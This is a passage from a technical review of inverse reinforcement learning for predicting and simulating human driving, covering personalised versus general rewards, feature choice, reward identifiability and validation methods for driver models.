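Huang and colleagues randomly selected 100 test vehicles, 50 that changed lane during the recording and 50 that did not. They took 50 five-second scenes from each vehicle's 50 to 70 seconds on camera, then used 35 randomly chosen scenes for fitting and the other 15 for testing. They fitted the general reward to 150 pooled scenes from 20 vehicles and tested it on the same scenes as the personalised rewards.

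A model's score was the distance from the driver's recorded final position to the nearest of the model's three most probable candidates. The average was 2.07 metres for the personalised rewards and 2.68 metres for the general reward, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). IDM combined with MOBIL missed by 4.50 metres, and a model that keeps the car at its current speed missed by 4.99 metres.

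In the training scenes, the personalised rewards gave the recorded path an average probability of about 13% (a geometric mean, calculated with the sampling formula). The general reward gave it about 9%, and a random choice among 33 candidate paths would give it 3%. The fitted rewards narrow down what a driver will do, but a single prediction would still often be wrong.

Huang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the model. The table gives the average error in the test scenes, in metres:

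| | Personalised | General |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| No interaction feature | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| Other vehicles never react | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Forecasts replace recorded futures in testing | 2.32 | 2.72 |
| Forecasts replace recorded futures in fitting | 2.35 | 3.16 |

Removing the interaction feature, which accounts for the braking a manoeuvre forces on others, raises the error by 0.13 metres for the personalised rewards and 0.73 metres for the general one. This fits the idea that drivers care about inconveniencing other people, although the feature could also reflect the danger of being hit from behind.

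When the other vehicles never react, the training error for the personalised rewards falls slightly, from 1.57 to 1.53 metres, but the test error rises. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is an effect of the partition function. If the surrounding cars keep to their recorded paths, many candidate trajectories crash or nearly crash, including some that would be safe on a real road because the car behind would slow down. With those alternatives nearly ruled out, the recorded path stands out more than it should, and the fitted weights carry over less well to new scenes.

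Forecasts matter most for practical use, because a car on the road has to predict what the surrounding vehicles will do. In the main experiment, the simulated driver knows what they really did over the next five seconds. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with IDM and MOBIL forecasting the other vehicles' movements, the personalised error rose to 2.32 metres while the general error barely changed, at 2.72. The advantage of personalising shrank from 0.61 to 0.41 metres. They explain that most drivers' rewards depend heavily on the risk features, which are wrong whenever the forecast is wrong.

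Recorded futures also contain information about the driver's choice. Suppose the driver moved left and the car behind in that lane slowed down to make room. In the simulation, that car slows down in every candidate, even those in which the driver stays in the original lane. Moving left therefore looks safer than it did when the driver made the decision.

### Overlapping scenes and three guesses

The 50 five-second scenes for each vehicle add up to 250 seconds, but no vehicle was in view for more than 70 seconds, so the scenes must overlap. If a vehicle was in view for a minute and its scenes were evenly spaced, they started about 1.1 seconds apart, and neighbouring scenes shared almost four of their five seconds. A lane change would then appear in several scenes, and because 35 of the 50 were used for fitting, at least one of those scenes was almost certainly in the training data. The personalised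 model was therefore often predicting a manoeuvre it had already been fitted to, at least in part.

The overlap between training and test scenes favours the personalised rewards over the general one, because at least 80 of the 100 test drivers contributed nothing to the general fit. Some of the 0.61-metre advantage could come from this overlap rather than from lasting differences between drivers. Even with the overlap, the personalised error rose from 1.57 metres in the training scenes to 2.07 metres in the test scenes. A cleaner test would fit the weights to the first 40 seconds of a recording and predict the rest.

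The clean test of a general reward is to leave whole drivers out of the fitting data. *NOVA* (2026), which searches for formulas that describe lane-change decisions, does this with 18,380 NGSIM decisions by 3,060 drivers, and reports all its lane-change results on 502 drivers who are not in the training data. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, did the same with a reward fitted much as Huang and colleagues' was. Ten pairs of people talked while riding side by side through an office building in small one-person vehicles. Morales and Ferreri fitted the weights ten times, leaving out a different pair each time, and ranked that pair's real choices among the candidates. The average rank was 0.898, where 1 would be the top of the list. One set of weights can evidently work for new people, at least when everyone has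 the same task in the same corridors.

The comparison with the rule-based models favours the reward models, because Huang and colleagues scored each reward model on the best of three predictions but scored IDM with MOBIL and the constant-speed model on only one. If the constant-speed model also predicted end points 2.5 metres ahead of and behind its first guess, its average error could fall from 4.99 to as little as 2.49 metres, below the general reward's 2.68. The real improvement would be smaller, because extra guesses help little where the first was already close. The published numbers are not enough to separate the effect of the rewards from that of the extra guesses.

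IDM and MOBIL also used a single set of parameters for all drivers. A fair baseline for the personalised rewards would be an IDM with a separate desired speed and time gap for each driver.

Another difficulty is that the jerk in recorded human paths could hardly match that of smooth polynomial candidates, because real drivers make small, uneven movements and the NGSIM position data add noise. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced each recorded path with a polynomial that has the same start and end conditions. This hardly affects the final position, on which they score the models, but it removes the details of what the driver did in between. If someone accelerated towards a gap, hesitated and braked again, the smoothed path may show only a gentle change of speed. The study thus provides evidence about where drivers end up, but little about how they get there.

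The candidates have the same limitation, since each contains one smooth change of speed and at most one lane change. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the five seconds into five steps with a new target at each one. With 33 options per step, there would be about 39 million combinations, so the engineer would have to choose which ones to simulate. The method also assumes that people plan five seconds ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the planning depth vary with the situation, but its driving data come from 47 people playing a simplified highway game.

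Finally, the test is open-loop. Each scene starts from the recording again, so an error of two metres never grows into a larger one.

### One reward per driver or one for everybody?

A car can collect hours of its owner's driving, but it sees the vehicle in the next lane for only a few seconds. Fitting a reward to a stranger's driving is therefore useful only if that is enough data to improve on a general reward.

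Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, tested fitted rewards on recordings of vehicles driving through German and American roundabouts with little interaction. They used 210 recordings for fitting and 60 for testing. A single reward for all drivers gave an average error of 9.91 metres. When they sorted the recordings into three groups by their features and fitted a reward to each group, the error fell to 8.67 metres. Finally, they fitted a separate reward to each recording and, for each new driver, combined the weights from the 19 recordings most similar to the first part of the driver's path. The error fell to 6.46 metres, about a third less than with the single reward. They chose 19 because it gave the lowest error, so this result is probably somewhat optimistic.

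Errors in metres are comparable only between models in the same test. Sun and colleagues' errors are much larger than the 0.23 metres that Wu and colleagues reported for the same fitting method, the local approximation. But Wu and colleagues' models were given the goal in advance, while Sun and colleagues' model had to predict how far the driver would get.

Fitting one reward to each driver also assumes that the driver is consistent. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) had one person follow a car in a driving simulator 30 times in each of nine scenarios. The driver's speed varied widely between repetitions of the same scenario. They fitted separate reward weights to every three-second segment and used the results as a distribution to sample from. In new runs, this predicted the driver's speed with an error of 1.43 m/s,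 against 1.88 m/s for a single set of weights. Three seconds of driving is too little data to estimate seven or even four weights precisely, so part of the spread in the weights is probably estimation noise and not a change in what the driver wanted.

The largest recent comparison, *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026), modelled 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Each driver minimises a personal cost function, and the solution is a set of plans in which no driver can lower their own cost by changing only their own plan. Ten parameters describe each driver, including a desired speed, a perception delay and weights on comfort and on keeping a gap.

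When the model's parameters were fitted to each vehicle and it was given the vehicle's destination, it reproduced the recorded paths with an average error of 1.00 metre. On 96 vehicles outside the fitting data, where it was given only the route, the error was 7.42 metres. Much of a personalised model's apparent accuracy thus depends on having been fitted to the same behaviour it reproduces.

In ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the fit ten times and tests on a different tenth of the data each time, this model was 0.93 metres more accurate than a reward fitted by sampling-based maximum-entropy IRL and 3.61 metres more accurate than SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator. The maximum-entropy reward was therefore about 2.7 metres more accurate than SUMO. All the models had the same information here, so this is better evidence that rewards outperform rules than the Hollywood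 Freeway comparison, although the traffic is slower and the manoeuvres are different.

The full model was only 0.33 metres more accurate than a version in which drivers planned independently, so most of its advantage over the fitted reward must come from something other than drivers' responses to each other.

### Rare manoeuvres

Average error in metres is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the events that matter most for safety. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) uses highD to predict cut-ins, where a driver moves into a tight gap and may force the car behind to brake. In each scene, a driver has a gap of 1.0 to 4.5 seconds in the next lane and is travelling 0.9 to 8.9 m/s faster or slower than the car behind that gap. The driver can cut in or stay, and the other driver can yield or keep going. The model assumes that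 both tend to pick the option with the higher expected score, as in maximum-entropy IRL, but that each driver's score depends on what the other is likely to do.

The best models classified more than 75% of the scenes correctly. However, at most 51% of the cut-ins they predicted happened, and they predicted at most 49% of the cut-ins that did happen. Song points out that overall accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. A model that always predicts "stay" is right in every scene without a cut-in. Another model is more accurate only if more than half of its predicted cut-ins happen, and at 51% the gain is almost nothing.

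The predictions are still useful, because the model that always predicts "stay" never warns of a cut-in. An earlier game-theoretic model, whose scores came from physical formulas, was right about only 4.4% of the cut-ins it predicted, though it was designed for lane changes in general. Song also found a trade-off between detailed features of the present moment, which made the warnings more reliable, and features of the previous few seconds, which helped the model catch more cut-ins. If an autonomous car braked for every warning, about half of its braking would be unnecessary, and it would still miss half the cut-ins.

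### Fitted rewards in 2026

Researchers still use the basic method of polynomial candidates and a linear maximum-entropy reward, but increasingly as one part of a larger system. In *SocialTraj* (2025), IRL estimates a single angle for each vehicle that describes how the driver balances their own interests against those of others, and a neural network uses this angle to predict the vehicle's path. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a learned reward to choose among trajectories that separate software had generated and checked for safety, and its planner drove a real car on the Las Vegas Strip.

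Huang and colleagues had left open whether their rewards could train a driver from scratch. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *HAD-Gen* on drone recordings of highway traffic, using almost the same polynomial candidates and fitting formula. They sorted 10,080 vehicles by how closely and how fast each approached the car ahead, and fitted one reward to each group. The normal group had 7,776 drivers and the cautious group had 2,297, but the "aggressive" reward was fitted to only seven.

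Driving policies trained on these rewards using only the recordings, with no simulated practice, left the road in more than 97% of cases. Wang and colleagues blame both the lack of practice and the rewards, which didn't penalize crashing or leaving the road.

Training in simulation, with the same policy controlling every car, worked much better. In two recordings outside the training data, 91% of vehicles under the "normal" policy reached the end of the road section. Distances and time gaps between vehicles were distributed much as in real traffic, although speeds peaked at about 40 m/s instead of 35. But 6.9% of the vehicles crashed, far more than on any real motorway.

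Other models show the same gap between predicting and driving. When Khakpour and colleagues simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings, their model collided in 43% of them. The recordings had not determined the weights on avoiding conflicts and on steering. Setting these weights from safety and comfort targets and stiffening the barrier against contact removed the collisions. Morales and Ferreri's planner, which had ranked people's choices well, kept its two vehicles in conversational formation 81% to 92% of the time in a simulated clear corridor, while the human pairs stayed in formation 53% to 56% of the time. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) calibrated eight driving models on highD and ran them on a simulated three-lane highway. The data-driven models crashed and left the road far more often than the rule-based ones, and IDM was among the three whose driving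 most resembled the recordings.

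## What belongs in the reward, and do its weights show what a driver wants?

A weight has meaning only together with the feature it multiplies, and the modeller chooses the features. If drivers judge risk by time but the reward measures it by distance, the weight on risk will be misleading, no matter how much data the modeller uses to fit it.

### Risk in metres or in seconds

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, measured risk by distance. Their safety feature adds up $e^{-d}$ over the surrounding cars, where $d$ is the distance to each. Huang and colleagues used the same curve with the time gap in the exponent. Time to collision is a third candidate. The three measures disagree about which of these invented scenes is dangerous:

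| | Distance | Time gap | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow queue, both cars at 5 m/s | 10 m | 2.0 s | never |
| Tailgating, both cars at 30 m/s | 10 m | 0.3 s | never |
| Closing on a lorry, 120 km/h against 85 km/h | 60 m | 1.8 s | 6.2 s |

By distance, the queue and the tailgating are equally risky. By time gap, the tailgating is riskier than the queue, but the approach to the lorry is nearly level with the queue, even though the driver has to act within six seconds. By time to collision, the approach to the lorry is the riskiest and the tailgating carries no risk. The results differ because the time gap is relevant to what happens if the car ahead brakes suddenly, while time to collision is relevant to what happens if both vehicles continue as they are.

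The weights depend on whether the reward uses distance or time gap. A driver who always keeps a time gap of 1.5 seconds is 7.5 metres behind the next car in a queue moving at 5 m/s and 45 metres behind it on a motorway at 30 m/s. In a distance-based reward, this driver looks bold in the queue and timid on the motorway, and no single weight fits both. If everyone in a recording drives at about the same speed, distance and time gap are proportional, so the two cannot be told apart from the data. A distance-based weight learned from the congested NGSIM freeways could therefore fit well there and fail on an open motorway.

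Ozkan and colleagues use different reward features in different situations. They count a three-second segment as steady following if the average time gap is under 6 seconds and the average inverse time to collision is under 0.05 per second, which corresponds to a collision 20 seconds away. In steady following, the reward penalises departures from a desired distance, which is a 5-metre minimum plus the distance covered in the driver's usual time gap. On an open road, the feature is $e^{-d}$. In unsteady traffic, it is the departure from the 5-metre minimum alone.

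They take the usual time gap from the recording. A driver who likes to stay two seconds back and one who prefers one second can therefore have the same weight, which only measures how strictly each of them keeps to their own gap. The roundabout study by Sun and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it sets one target speed for everybody, calculated from the curvature of the path and a fixed acceleration of 1.8 m/s². This gives 6 m/s on a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Someone who prefers to take that bend at 7.5 m/s is always off target, so the fit gives speed a low weight, as if this driver didn't care about it.

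### Courtesy

Huang and colleagues' interaction feature counts the braking that a manoeuvre forces on others. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* has a more general version, in which inconvenience is the increase in the other driver's cost:

$$C_{\text{court}}=\max\{0,\;C_{\text{other}}-C_{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here $C_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's cost given what the car does, and $C_{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost they could have had otherwise. The car minimises its own cost plus $\lambda_c$ times this term.

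Sun and colleagues try three meanings of "otherwise": the car is not there, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. Suppose a driver wants to turn right onto a road where the car is coming from the left. If the car had carried on as before, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so under the third meaning the car causes no inconvenience and goes first. Under the other two, it slows down and lets the driver in.

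The maximum in the formula means that the car gets no reward for making the other driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory from behavioural economics, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. MOBIL's politeness factor counts a follower's gains and losses equally.

In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a car with a larger $\lambda_c$ left more room when it merged in front of a human driver, and at a higher speed it merged behind instead. With a very large $\lambda_c$, a car stuck behind an obstacle on a two-way road, with a human driver approaching, backed up to stop the car behind it from pulling out. Sun and colleagues accept that this may not be practical on real roads.

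To find out whether people are courteous, they took 153 left lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 and fitted a cost function to 100 of them, once with the courtesy term and once without. An extra feature can be expected to improve the fit to the training data, so the other 53 lane changes are the real test. There, the cost with courtesy produced paths closer to the human ones and left bigger gaps for the driver behind. The weights changed too:

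| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Departure from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

The features have different units, so each feature's weight can be compared between the two columns but not with the weights of other features. Adding one feature cut the weight on speed to about a hundredth of its value and raised the weight on jerk more than a hundredfold. The left column seems to describe drivers in a hurry and the right column smooth and considerate ones, though both describe the same 100 lane changes. The right column is more credible because it predicts better, but adding another missing feature might change the weights again.

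The courtesy weight may also include some self-protection. The safety feature in this study measures only distance, so it treats a car 10 metres behind the same whether it is closing fast or dropping back. The courtesy term does respond to closing speed, because a fast follower has to brake, so a driver who is only afraid of being hit from behind would seem courteous. Huang and colleagues' reward has a separate feature for risk from behind, and removing the interaction feature still made their predictions worse. That is some evidence that drivers mind making others brake, beyond the danger to themselves. *SocialTraj* estimates a related quantity for each driver, an angle known as social value orientation.

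### Hand-made features or a neural network

In a linear reward, each feature contributes independently of the others. Rusu and colleagues test whether a fitted reward includes interactions between features by holding all but two at their median values, varying those two, and subtracting what each contributes separately. Whatever remains is the interaction. In their museum data, the reward for being near one exhibit depended on the distance to another. Only the rewards based on distance in a curved space captured this. The neural network failed to, and a linear reward cannot represent interactions between its features.

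Driving must involve many interactions between features, since a ten-metre gap is plenty in a queue but far too little at 120 km/h. A hand-made feature can have an interaction built in. The time gap, for example, is distance divided by speed, so an engineer who uses it supplies a relationship that a network would need to learn from data.

A network's flexibility also makes its reward harder to interpret. Rawat and Rust point out that a perfect fit is always available. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the driver takes action $a$ in state $s$, then the reward

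$$\hat r(s,a)=\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

explains the behaviour exactly. It is also empty, because it just lists the driver's habits under another name. A flexible enough network could learn this reward, and its predictions would give no sign that anything was wrong. Seven weights on speed, jerk and risk can't reproduce arbitrary habits, so if the reward really has that form, the data can determine it. If the form is wrong, the weights will still look precise.

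One compromise is a network that takes the situation as input and outputs the weights of a linear reward. An engineer can then read the weights at any moment, but can't tell from them why they change.

### One reward, many rewards, or a distribution

Sun and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the differences between their three groups of roundabout drivers. Ten students each watched 60 videos of driving generated from the group rewards, and said whether the driver preferred to keep to a desired speed, to minimise acceleration, or neither. Their answers agreed well with the fitted groups. In a second study, the same students compared simulated drives with a real one, and their answers favoured both the group rewards and the rewards combined from similar recordings over the single reward.

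All ten students had a technical background in autonomous driving, and the answer options closely followed the features in the reward. The first study also used simulated drives. It shows that people can recognise a set of weights from the resulting driving, which makes the groups useful labels, but not that the real drivers had those preferences.

Sun and colleagues also ran a test with known preferences, simulating 2,000 trajectories by agents of two kinds whose preferences varied within each kind. A single reward for everyone gave an average error of 5.6 centimetres, while using the reward of the one most similar trajectory gave 0.3 centimetres. Averaging over more neighbours increased the error. On the real recordings, averaging over more neighbours reduced it, which they attribute to real data being noisy and sparse. A reward fitted to a single real recording is therefore a poor measure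 of that driver's preferences, even if a collection of such rewards predicts well.

Ozkan and colleagues describe one driver's rewards with a distribution over whole lists of weights. They fitted it with a copula, a statistical tool that preserves the dependence between variables. If the driver's weight on acceleration tends to be high when the weight on distance is low, the sampled lists show the same pattern. Sampling each weight separately would produce combinations that the driver never showed.

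The evaluation compared the model's runs with the average of the driver's recorded runs, which doesn't test whether the model's runs vary as much as the driver's. The spread may come from changes in the driver's priorities, but also from estimation noise or something about the scene that the features miss. The source hardly matters for prediction, where the evidence favours a distribution of rewards rather than a single one. But only the spread that comes from changing priorities is relevant to what the driver wants.

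### Strong preferences or careful choices

Write $\beta$ for the driver's consistency, so that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$. Now make every weight ten times larger and the driver ten times less consistent:

$$P(\zeta)\;\propto\; e^{\frac{\beta}{10}\,(10\,\theta)\cdot f_\zeta}$$

$$\phantom{P(\zeta)}\;=\;e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$$

Multiplying all of a driver's reward weights by ten and dividing the parameter for how consistently they choose by ten leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A driver with strong preferences who chooses carelessly therefore behaves exactly like a driver with mild preferences who chooses carefully. If one driver's weight on risk is −6 and another's is −3, the first may dislike risk twice as much, or may just choose more consistently.

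Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change their ratios. A driver with a weight of 2 on speed and −6 on risk will accept 0.1 more risk in return for 0.3 more speed, and so will a driver with weights of 20 and −60. In their simulated test, Sun and colleagues described each agent by the ratio of its weight on staying on target to its weight on control effort, because only this ratio affects the agent's best path.

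Ratios of weights still depend on how the features are scaled, though. Huang and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset. If one reckless driver doubles the largest risk value, everyone else's risk feature is halved, and their weights on risk have to double to describe the same behaviour. The list of features matters even more. Adding the courtesy term to the cost function for Interstate 80 changed the ratio of the speed weight to the jerk weight by a factor of about 12,000.

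### A wrong belief can look like a preference

Suppose a driver has a weight of −6 on Huang and colleagues' front-risk feature, $e^{-h}$, but overestimates every time gap by one second. When the real gap is one second, the driver believes it is two and counts a penalty of $-6e^{-2}$, or −0.81. An analyst who takes the true gap from the recording needs a weight that gives the same penalty at one second, which is −2.2. The substitution works at every gap, because

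$$-6\,e^{-(h+1)}=-\frac{6}{e}\,e^{-h}\approx-2.2\,e^{-h}$$

No amount of data on the gaps this driver accepts can distinguish a cautious person who misjudges gaps from one who judges them accurately but doesn't much mind risk. If the dashboard displayed the true time gap, the cautious driver would drop back and the other would carry on as before. An autonomous car that combined accurate sensors with the fitted weight of −2.2 would accept gaps that a cautious owner would refuse if they judged them accurately.

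The same confusion can arise with courtesy. A driver who pulls out in front of a faster car may not mind making it brake, or may believe it won't have to.

Rawat and Rust ask whether observed behaviour can jointly determine the reward, the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much the person discounts the future. With 10 states and 3 actions, behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, two probabilities for each state. By their count, the reward, beliefs and discount factor contain 321 unknowns. The data can determine them only if the analyst adds assumptions.

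Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They can instead assume that the reward is known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust's example is a 2025 study of professional tennis players, in which winning the game counts as 1 and losing it as 0. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer what players believe about their chances from where they choose to serve. Driving has no known reward of this kind, so driver models mostly fix the beliefs and infer the reward. Huang and colleagues' main experiment goes beyond rational expectations, because its simulated driver knows what the surrounding cars really did next. The weights then have to account for any mistake the real driver made. In models with limited perception, some of these mistakes are correctly explained by the driver's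 beliefs instead.

### Patience

Overtaking has a cost now and a benefit later. Say that pulling out costs a driver 2 units of discomfort and effort, and that driving faster is then worth $g$ units in each of the next five seconds. If the driver is just willing to overtake, the benefit must equal the cost. A driver who values later seconds as much as the present one needs $5g=2$, so $g=0.4$. A driver who values each second 30% less than the one before needs

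$$g\,(0.7+0.7^2+0.7^3+0.7^4+0.7^5)=1.94\,g=2$$

so $g$ is about 1.03. Both drivers pull out at the same point, but one of them cares more than twice as much about speed.

The length of the plan has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues add up the features over five seconds, leaving out anything later. A driver who looks ten seconds ahead would overtake at $g=0.2$, but a five-second model would give a value of 0.4 for this driver. The weights on risk can be wrong for a similar reason. Tailgating brings the driver close to the next gap immediately, while the danger comes later, so impatience can look like a taste for risk.

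Rawat and Rust cite recent results showing that the discount factor can be identified under certain conditions, for example by observing experts who plan over different horizons. The motorway recordings can't be used this way because nobody knows how far ahead each driver was planning.

### When the true reward matters

If two rewards give every manoeuvre the same probability, they predict equally well. A modeller who only wants predictions therefore doesn't need to know which one the driver has, as long as they use the model in the conditions in which it was fitted. Someone predicting traffic near Cologne from recordings made there, for example, doesn't need the true reward.

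The reply fails when the conditions change. In the earlier example of a single lane change, two sets of weights gave the same probabilities for the three options, although one had a weight of +0.2 on discomfort and the other −0.13. On an empty road where both drivers can move over gently or sharply, the driver with the positive weight prefers the sharp manoeuvre and the driver with the negative weight prefers the gentle one.

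Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of rewards that are equivalent in one environment and not in another, following work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. Take a driver who discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, and add three amounts to the true reward: +2.7 for moving into the left lane, −0.3 for each step of staying there, and −3 for moving back. A driver who moves left, stays for one step and returns collects

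$$2.7-0.9\times0.3-0.81\times3=0$$

The additions cancel for any other sequence too, so they don't change what the driver does. A modeller who read them as preferences would conclude that the driver likes moving left but dislikes being on the left.

Now suppose traffic is so dense that an attempt to move left succeeds only half the time. The model still adds 2.7 for every attempt, but after a failed one the car is still in the right lane, so the model never subtracts the 2.7 again. A car that planned with this reward would try to pull out far too often. A neural network can represent such additions but a reward made only of speed, jerk and risk cannot, which is a point in favour of short lists of features.

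This kind of change is common in vehicle design. A new road may allow speeds that the recordings don't contain. A new car may accelerate harder or take longer to change lane. In a new kind of traffic, the other vehicles may react differently. If drivers learn that autonomous cars always give way, they may cut in front of these cars more often because their beliefs have changed, even though their preferences haven't. A reward that has absorbed the old beliefs will not predict this change in behaviour.

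An experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018), which Rawat and Rust recount, shows how large the effect can be. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by imitation, then lost the use of two legs. It failed completely with a policy copied from the demonstrations. A second method separated the reward from the parts that depended on the robot's original body, and with that reward the robot learned to crawl. But this method's mathematical guarantee requires an environment without randomness and a reward that depends only on the state. A driver's reward doesn't meet the second condition, because penalties for jerk and harsh steering depend on the driver's actions.

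In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) address the case where several rewards fit the data and no further data is available. They recommend the behaviour that does best on average over a bounded set of the fitting rewards, and prove that planning with the average reward of that set produces it. Most methods instead pick one fitting reward and hope that it is right, which they consider too optimistic. Preparing for the worst of the fitting rewards can be too cautious.

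The average depends on which set of rewards the modeller averages over, and a set that looks neutral may not be. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some behaviours more probable than others before the modeller has seen any demonstrations. Averaging also can't supply missing information. The midpoint of the two discomfort weights above is +0.035, so the averaged driver would be almost indifferent between a gentle and a sharp lane change, unlike a driver with either of the original weights.

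Some predictions for new conditions are reliable even when the reward is uncertain, because every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction. Rawat and Rust cite results from 2021 and 2026 that show this. A modeller can check this for a particular change in conditions by fitting several different rewards and comparing their predictions.

A car's owner drives on wet and dry roads, in town and on the motorway, so the modeller can also use the varied demonstrations that Cao and colleagues call for. These can narrow down the reward, provided the owner judges each situation roughly correctly.

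## Does a fitted model drive like the person it was fitted to?

One way to test a fitted model is to give a simulated car the weights fitted to one driver's lane change, start it where that driver was when the recording began, and let it choose its own speed and steering. If the weights describe the driver, the car should also change lane, at about the same moment and with similar gaps. Siebinga and colleagues ran this test on thousands of drivers from the highD recordings. Only 40% of the cars changed lane, and 27% crashed. Most studies use simpler measures of similarity, some of which can miss a crash.

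### Distance from the recorded path

The usual measure is displacement error, the distance between the predicted and the real position. Researchers report it as an average over the whole prediction or only for the last instant.

Displacement error can rank a model that wrongly predicts a crash above one that correctly predicts none. Suppose two cars, each 2 metres wide, drive side by side in the middle of 4-metre lanes, which leaves 2 metres between them, and both stay in lane. One model predicts that the left car will drift steadily to the right during the last two seconds of a five-second prediction, until the cars touch. Its average error is 0.4 metres and its final error is 2 metres, about the average for Huang and colleagues' personalised rewards on the Hollywood Freeway. Another model keeps the left car in its lane but makes it 1 m/s too fast, and predicts no collision. Its average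 error is 2.5 metres and its final error is 5 metres.

Measuring each vehicle's error separately can also miss a crash. If a model places each of two cars one metre too close to the other, both errors are small, but the cars can collide. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes two remedies: a joint displacement error, which scores the positions of all vehicles together, and a scene collision rate, which counts contacts between simulated vehicles.

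In a closed-loop test, displacement error is also no longer meaningful once the simulated traffic has diverged from the recording. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car in a dangerous situation that never arose in reality. Returning abruptly to the recorded path would reduce the error, but it may not be the realistic next action.

### Probabilities and safety margins

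Likelihood is the probability a model assigns to what the driver actually did. A model gets some credit if the driver's choice was plausible under the model, even if it was not the most probable option.

However, likelihood depends on the alternatives the model compares. The local approximation never compares a lane change with staying in lane, so a recorded lane change can have a high likelihood even if staying in lane and hitting the lorry would score better. Modellers may also skew the probabilities on purpose. Song gave extra weight to cut-ins during fitting because missing one is dangerous, and the fitted models often overestimate the probability of cut-ins.

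Safety margins such as the time gap and the inverse time to collision are closer to what drivers care about, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the manoeuvre. A driver about to pull out can close in on a lorry quickly and still be in control, while the same closing speed is alarming in someone who intends to stay behind, so an average over both kinds of driver doesn't describe either.

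### The manoeuvre first, then the margins

Siebinga and colleagues therefore propose to validate a driver model in three steps before anyone builds it into a car.

For data, researchers prefer recordings made by drones or fixed cameras without the drivers' knowledge, because people may drive differently when they know they are being recorded. The scenes should match the traffic in which the car will operate. Researchers should select them by type of manoeuvre, such as all lane changes or all unprotected left turns. Selecting by narrower details, such as only vehicles above a certain speed, would remove variety that the model has to handle.

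To check the tactical behaviour, the researcher lists the manoeuvres the model could produce and writes simple rules that put every simulated run in exactly one category. For a motorway, Siebinga and colleagues use collision, leaving the road, lane change and car following, and check them in that order. A run with a lane change and then a crash counts as a crash, because a car that received this prediction would act to avoid the crash. Leaving the road comes next because a vehicle leaving the road changes the scene for everyone else. The researcher does no further checks on runs in which the model did something no recorded person did.

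For the remaining runs, the researcher checks the operational behaviour by comparing how the model and the person carried out each manoeuvre. The researcher does this separately for each manoeuvre, using measures from research on human drivers. For both lane changes and car following, Siebinga and colleagues plot the inverse time to collision against the time gap, so each approach to another vehicle appears as a curve.

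How much deviation is acceptable depends on the car that will use the model. If a planner can still drive safely when the predictions are wrong by a certain amount, a model within that amount is good enough. Siebinga and colleagues want researchers to publish the deviation anyway, since other designers may reuse the model in a car that tolerates less error.

### 3,279 simulated drivers

They tried the workflow on a reward model that they rebuilt from a published interaction-aware controller. The reward has four features: the squared difference from a desired speed, closeness to the middle of a lane, closeness to the edge of the road, and closeness to other vehicles. Leaving out a constant factor, the collision feature is

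$$\phi_{\text{collision}}=e^{-\Delta x^2/2\sigma_x^2}\;e^{-\Delta y^2/2\sigma_y^2}$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between the centres of the two vehicles along and across the road. It equals 1 where the centres coincide and falls off in all directions. The constants are the same for every driver. Siebinga and colleagues compared several values on the first 15 lane changes and set $\sigma_y$ to 1.4 metres, while 15 and 20 metres worked equally well for $\sigma_x$.

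They took 57 of the 60 highD recordings and extracted all 5,581 trajectories with a single lane change to the left. They left out lane changes to the right because German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and no feature in the reward represents this rule. They used each vehicle's highest recorded speed as its desired speed. They then fitted separate weights to each lane change with the local approximation, using a planning horizon of five video frames, or 0.2 seconds.

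The fitting failed for 2,302 lane changes, or 41%. The speed feature seems to be responsible, and a simplified calculation shows how. Take a single instant, this feature alone, and speed as the driver's action. The reward is $\theta(v-v_d)^2$, with slope $2\theta(v-v_d)$ and curvature $2\theta$. Putting these into the local approximation gives

$$\log P\approx\theta\,(v-v_d)^2+\tfrac12\log(-2\theta)-\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

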